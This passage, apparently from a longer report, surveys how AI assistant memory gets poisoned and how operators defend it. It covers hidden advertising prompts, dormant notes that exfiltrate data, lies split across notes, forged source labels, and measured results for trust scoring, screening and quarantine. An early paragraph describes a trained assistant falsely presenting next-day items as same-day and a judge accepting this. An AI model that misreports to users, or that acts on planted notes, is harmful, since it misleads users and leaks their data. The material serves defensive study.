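| Follow-up messages only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then follow-ups | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases greatly improved the rankings, while follow-ups mainly improved the responses. A purchase is a stronger sign of approval than a compliment because it costs money, though it doesn't show whether the customer was still satisfied a week later. Customers who left without buying had no influence on the first stage.

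The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether each problem had been resolved, and one published example suggests that it may have been too lenient. A customer wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day. The assistant's original reply listed sets from brands such as NASA Marvel and Playboy, all marked for next-day delivery. The trained model recommended sets from the same brands but presented them as meeting the requirement, and the judge accepted this. The example doesn't show that any of them could have arrived that day. A judge that checks whether a reply addresses a complaint but not whether it is true can reward the same behaviour that the customers in the booking simulation rewarded.

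The main experiments in *Learning on the Job* (2026) did not include dishonest customers. The agents kept their weights fixed and learned by saving lessons from finished tasks, and the feedback after each task was always correct. The results show what agents can learn under ideal conditions, but not what they would save after mistaken or dishonest feedback.

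## Assistant memory: what a single saved note can do

A saved note can change an assistant's next conversation without any training, so it skips the checks a retrained model goes through before release. A thumbs-up is combined with other users' feedback before it changes a shared model, but a note usually stays in one user's account, where other users' input can't dilute it. Some of the usual controls, such as influence caps and reputation weights, therefore have no effect, because a single account always has 100% of the influence.

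Arrival speed and account history don't help much either, because a single note doesn't create a burst and the account that saves it belongs to the victim, whose record may be spotless. The most useful remaining evidence is the note's provenance. An assistant asked to summarise a web page may save a sentence from it alongside the user's own preferences, even though the user didn't write the page.

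### Advertisements saved as memories

Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were already exploiting assistant memory. Over 60 days, they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Companies hid such prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

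Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Several prompts concerned health or finance, where biased advice could do serious harm. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save entire advertisements. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Trusting a whole website can also mean trusting strangers who post in its comment section.

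These figures are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

Microsoft advised security teams to search links to assistants for words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but an advertiser could presumably avoid these words. Recording that the prompt came from a link would be a more reliable defence. If the operator instead labels everything in the input box as the user's own words, the advertisement gets the same trust as the user.

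In June 2026 Microsoft published guidance on protecting memory, with five principles:

- Save a note only if it reflects what the user wants, and record where it came from.
- Control access to memory with ordinary software, not with instructions to the model.
- Check notes again for relevance, age and tampering before using them.
- Keep logs that let investigators trace every change.
- Let users see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers.

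In Microsoft 365 Copilot, classifiers look for malicious instructions and strip them out before anything is saved. Another check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user intended. Microsoft gave no figures for how often these checks succeed.

The guidance also describes a delayed attack. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves a note that makes it send the user's schedule to the attacker. A filter that examines only the latest message would find nothing wrong.

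### Screening notes before saving them

Screening works best against notes that contain instructions to the assistant and is much weaker against plain lies. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. For example, if the user had 20 Spotify playlists, the exchanges gave the number as 15.

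These 360 notes made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis' screening rejected none of them, although it caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The false notes contained no instructions, so detecting them would have required checking them against the right answer.

A consistency check can do better because it compares a new note with existing ones. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this and other defences on ten language models, using 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest kind, a single note contains the whole lie, such as a false address for a company's software service. In the second, the attacker spreads the lie over several notes that look harmless. One note lists two environments for running the software, another describes the new one as faster, and a third gives the attacker's address for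 the new one. The third kind is a dormant note, such as an instruction to send a hidden copy of every month-end financial report to an outside address.

The table shows how often the model gave the answer or took the action the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single note | Lie spread over several notes | Dormant note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
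| Source weighting at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Combined defences | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check worked well against single notes but missed many of the spread-out lies, because each part was plausible when it arrived. Source weighting had almost no effect on single notes but worked better than the consistency check against spread-out lies, which succeed only if the assistant retrieves all the parts together. If each of three notes has an independent 80% chance of being retrieved, all three appear 51% of the time. Lowering each chance to 50% reduces this to 12.5%, so source weighting can stop the lie even if it only mildly lowers each note's chance of retrieval.

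An operator can also set an admission threshold and save only notes whose trust score exceeds it. The result depends on what assigns the score. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested a threshold on an assistant for hospital records, using attacks that told it to look up one patient's data under another patient's number. The same language model ran the assistant and judged how trustworthy its notes were. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate notes, so the assistant remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them malicious. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the malicious notes from the 28 harmless ones.

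Instead of rejecting a doubtful note, the operator can quarantine it, keeping it but not letting the assistant use it until the user or another source confirms it. This preserves true information from unfamiliar sources, but users may approve notes without reading them if the assistant asks too often.

### The lower of two scores

A note's wording is also a poor basis for trust, because the attacker chooses it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, used a language model to estimate a claim's reliability from how confidently it was phrased. False claims in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, while hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh therefore combined this score with one for the channel the claim came through:

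trust = the lower of (source score, content score)

Suppose a web page confidently claims that a company has moved its database to a new system. If the source score is 0.2 and the content score is 0.9, the note gets the lower score, 0.2. An average would give it 0.55, so an attacker could gain trust by sounding sure. Likewise, if a user with a source score of 0.9 says "I think we may have moved it", and this wording scores 0.3, the note gets 0.3.

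Singh's memory uses the trust score r to update the probability of each possible fact. When there are two possible values, each note multiplies the odds in favour of its claim by

r ÷ (1 − r)

A note with a trust of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the value it supports by 9, one with 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and one with 0.2 divides them by 4. If both values start equally likely and four notes with a trust of 0.9 support the true one, the odds in its favour are 6,561 to 1. The table shows how many false notes an attacker needs to overturn those odds.

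| Trust in each false note | False notes needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | Impossible |
| 0.55 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 5 |

Singh's simulations fit this pattern. When the source score was 0.2, up to 50 false notes never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted ones. A memory that always accepted the latest note failed after one false note, and one that went by majority failed once there were ten. The lower-of-two rule protected the memory at source scores up to 0.5 but failed above about 0.55.

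The neutral point is 0.5 only when there are two possible values. With six, it falls to 1/6 (about 0.17), so a false note with a trust of 0.2 slightly helps the attacker. By Singh's formula, 69 such notes would overturn the four trusted ones. An attacker might therefore invent several alternative values before promoting one.

The rule also makes the memory less likely to accept true corrections from poorly rated sources. When Singh gave a reliable source a score of 0.3, accuracy on contradictory claims fell from 100% to 54%. If a source scores below the neutral point, repeating a correction lowers the confidence assigned to it, as if the source usually lied. An operator could make the neutral point the minimum score, so that poor sources have no effect rather than a negative one. A flood of false notes from them would still fail, but a true correction would also fail unless a better source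 confirmed it.

All of this assumes the source scores are right. Singh assigned them in advance and did not test how a real system would determine them.

### Keeping the label through summaries

A source label is useful only if it stays with the information. In Singh's simulations, an attacker sent a false claim through a tool the assistant trusted. The attack always succeeded when the note took on the tool's high score, and always failed when the note kept the score of its original source. Singh said the defence requires tracking the original source, but did not build a system that does this for every tool.

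Many assistants condense conversations and documents into short notes, and a summary can turn "a web page claims that the supplier has a new bank account" into "the supplier has a new bank account". *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering. The summary drops the source and the suspicious wording but keeps the claim. Under the paper's defence, the memory platform stores the source, trust level and history of changes with every note, and summarising a note can't raise its authority.

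The simplest way to apply the lower-of-two rule to a summary is to give it the lowest trust score of anything it draws on. If it combines the database claim, at 0.2, with a user's statement, at 0.9, the summary gets 0.2. This is safe but wasteful. If 5% of notes have low trust and each summary combines 30 random notes, about 79% of summaries would contain at least one low-trust note, so most of the memory would end up with a low score. Summarising trusted and untrusted notes separately would avoid much of this loss.

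A memory system also needs a way to restore trust in a note. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes raising a note's authority only if at least two independent, trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the specific action. A company's internal register and a confirmation from its bank would count as two sources, but two copies of one web page would not. Source diversity can therefore help even when a memory has only one user, but the assistant has to find the second source itself.

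### Choosing which notes to use

When a user asks a question, the assistant usually retrieves the notes whose meaning is most similar to it. Source weighting adds a bonus for trust. Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks notes by

score = a × similarity + b × trust

An ordinary user's note has a trust of 0.7, and one from an untrusted channel has 0. By default, the weight on similarity (a) was 0.60 and the weight on trust (b) was 0.15. Suppose a true note from an ordinary user has a similarity of 0.5, and a false note from an untrusted channel, worded to match the expected question, has 0.82. The false note ranks first, with a score of 0.492 against 0.405. The false notes in Karunanidhi's test had about this advantage, and the default setting made no significant difference to accuracy.

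When a is 0.45 and b is 0.35, the true note scores 0.470 and the false one 0.369. But even an untrusted note that matched the question perfectly would score only 0.450, less than the trusted note with a similarity of 0.5. The heavier weight therefore almost completely excludes untrusted notes, including true ones.

| Contents of the memory | Light weight or none | Heavier weight |
|---|---:|---:|
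| False notes from untrusted channels | 30–32% | 47.5% |
| The same, plus many harmless untrusted notes | 32% | 70% |
| No false notes, but all the answers come from untrusted channels | 86% | 4% |

The 70% is probably too favourable, because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer, and excluding them removed distractions. In the last row, the assistant couldn't retrieve any note that contained an answer. It usually said it didn't know, which is less harmful than giving the attacker's answer but still makes the memory useless. Karunanidhi suggested reserving some space for untrusted sources while limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from them. That would avoid excluding them entirely, but nobody has tested it on Aegis yet.

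Operators can also lower a note's trust score as it ages. The hospital assistant did this and ignored notes whose score had fallen below a threshold. In a simulation of this filter, a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the 54 malicious notes, because they all started at 1.0. Singh's memory system also includes decay, which gradually makes all possible values equally likely if nothing confirms them, but the experiments never triggered it.

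Age is weak evidence that a note is false. If trust in a note halves every 180 days and the assistant ignores notes below 0.5, a true note about a drug allergy that starts at 0.9 disappears after 153 days, while a malicious note that starts at 1.0 lasts 180. The attacker can also plant the false note again, whereas a user who has already mentioned an allergy has little reason to repeat it. An operator could let addresses and job titles fade but keep allergies and birth dates, or ask the user to confirm an important note before it expires. Expiry can also come too late to stop a dormant note triggered by an event such as a month-end report, which is at most a few weeks away.

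Agents on phones and robots have to discard some notes because their storage is limited. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to choose which ones. Discarding the oldest or least recently used notes saved as much space as the researchers' own method, but left poisoning success at 0.75, the same as keeping everything. Their method scores each note by subtracting its likely harm from its usefulness and dividing the result by its size. The harm estimate rises if a note has a doubtful origin or resembles an instruction. The method reduced poisoning success to zero, but when the researchers removed these two signs from the score, it rose back to 0.75.

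### Checking before the assistant acts

The risk of relying on a saved note depends on what the assistant uses it for. A doubtful web claim may be good enough for suggesting a restaurant but not for changing a supplier's bank details. The defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* therefore lets the assistant keep and read untrusted notes. It checks the source of the notes behind an action before the assistant carries it out, and requires stronger evidence for riskier actions.

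Letting the assistant remember unconfirmed information but not act on it keeps much of the usefulness that is lost when notes are excluded at retrieval. If an email from a supplier contains a new account number, the assistant can remember it and mention it to the user, but it can't send money there until someone confirms it. Louck's rule similarly prevents information from an untrusted origin from authorising an action. According to Karunanidhi, this design stopped every attack in Louck's own tests without blocking legitimate uses.

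Checks on actions do little against the notes that Microsoft found, because those notes are meant to influence advice. If an assistant recommends a financial company because of a hidden instruction, the user makes the payment and the assistant never takes a risky action. The assistant could instead mention the note whenever it affects a recommendation, for example by saying that it was asked to treat this company as a trusted source. A user who never made that request would have good reason to delete the note.

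### The cost when nobody is attacking

Most conversations are harmless, so a defence that rarely stops an attack can still affect thousands of ordinary answers. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured this effect by running each defence three times on five long conversations that contained no attacks, with 255 questions about them.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---:|---|
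| Search for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Source check | 0% | Nothing |
| Language model screens each message | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Language model screens each retrieved note | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved notes |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved notes |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the test was too small to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points. An earlier version of the study reported that screening retrieved notes lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different language model to answer the questions in that test.

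The filter that screened retrieved notes made some mistakes that accuracy alone did not reveal. It withheld at least one note from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld notes, the content justified only two of the removals. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but in only three cases was the assistant's answer correct without the filter and wrong with it. The filter judged each note without the question or the original message, so giving it that context might prevent some of these errors.

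Bhowmik's results are consistent with Karunanidhi's, because every message in Bhowmik's conversations counted as coming from the user and the source check had nothing to block. Source weighting reduces accuracy when the assistant needs information from emails, websites or tools. If a tenth of its answers depend on such sources, Karunanidhi's estimate implies that the heavier weight would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The heavier weight raised accuracy by 17.5 points on questions the attacker had targeted, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers targeted nearly half of all questions. It could still be worthwhile where a false answer is much worse than no answer, such as in medicine.

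### When agents share one memory

When users share an assistant's memory, a note saved by one of them can affect all the others. All staff share the hospital assistant's memory because one doctor's question may help another. If someone gets the assistant to save a false note that patient A's records are now under patient B's number, every doctor who asks about patient A may see patient B's history.

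But a shared memory also contains other users' honest notes, which offer some protection. When Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attacked an empty memory, the assistant used the wrong patient's data 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. After they added six honest notes, including two about the patient, these rates fell to about 7% and zero. The assistant retrieved only three notes per question, so the honest notes often displaced the malicious ones. When it retrieved ten, the rates rose to 38% and 27%. As with language model training, honest data on the same topic mattered most, so a new patient with no earlier notes would not have this protection.

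Source scores remain useful when agents exchange notes. Wu and colleagues connected two small computers, each controlling a robot arm, to a larger one that shared its notes with them. Poisoning succeeded 3% of the time when the receiving agents checked where notes came from, and 62% to 64% of the time without this check, depending on the language model. Each agent calculated the risk itself instead of relying on the sender's rating of its own trustworthiness.

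An attacker can try to forge a note's source label. When Wu and colleagues made 15 malicious notes look as if the receiving agent had written them, poisoning success in their benchmark rose from zero to 0.30. Against an unprotected memory, four malicious notes were enough to reach 0.75. The agents were still partly protected because the method also considers whether a note resembles an instruction. An operator can make forgery harder by having the memory software record the source, so that agents can't write their own labels.

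The operator can also give each agent that writes to a shared memory a trust score based on its past behavior. In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) simulated an agent that behaved honestly for 100 operations and then began to save contradictory information. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 needed to write to the memory.

The score protects against the agent's later notes, but those it has already saved remain. Bhardwaj did not report how many bad notes the agent saved before its score fell below 0.3. If the score counts every operation equally, an agent with a long honest record can save many bad notes before its score falls that far. An agent that starts at 2 ÷ 3 and completes 100 honest operations has a score of 102 ÷ 103, and it would have to save 237 bad notes to bring that down to 0.3. Bhardwaj's score evidently reacts faster, since it fell below that level within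 100. But Microsoft's advertisers needed only one note, and an agent that saved a single lie would keep nearly all its reputation.

SuperLocalMemory also records which agent created each note, that agent's trust level at the time, and who has changed the note since. If an agent turns hostile, the operator can use this record to find and delete everything it wrote. When Gao and colleagues removed planted notes from the retrieved material, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. When a lie was spread over several notes, they had to remove the parts together. If other agents have already copied the lie into their own summaries, the operator has to find and rebuild those summaries too.
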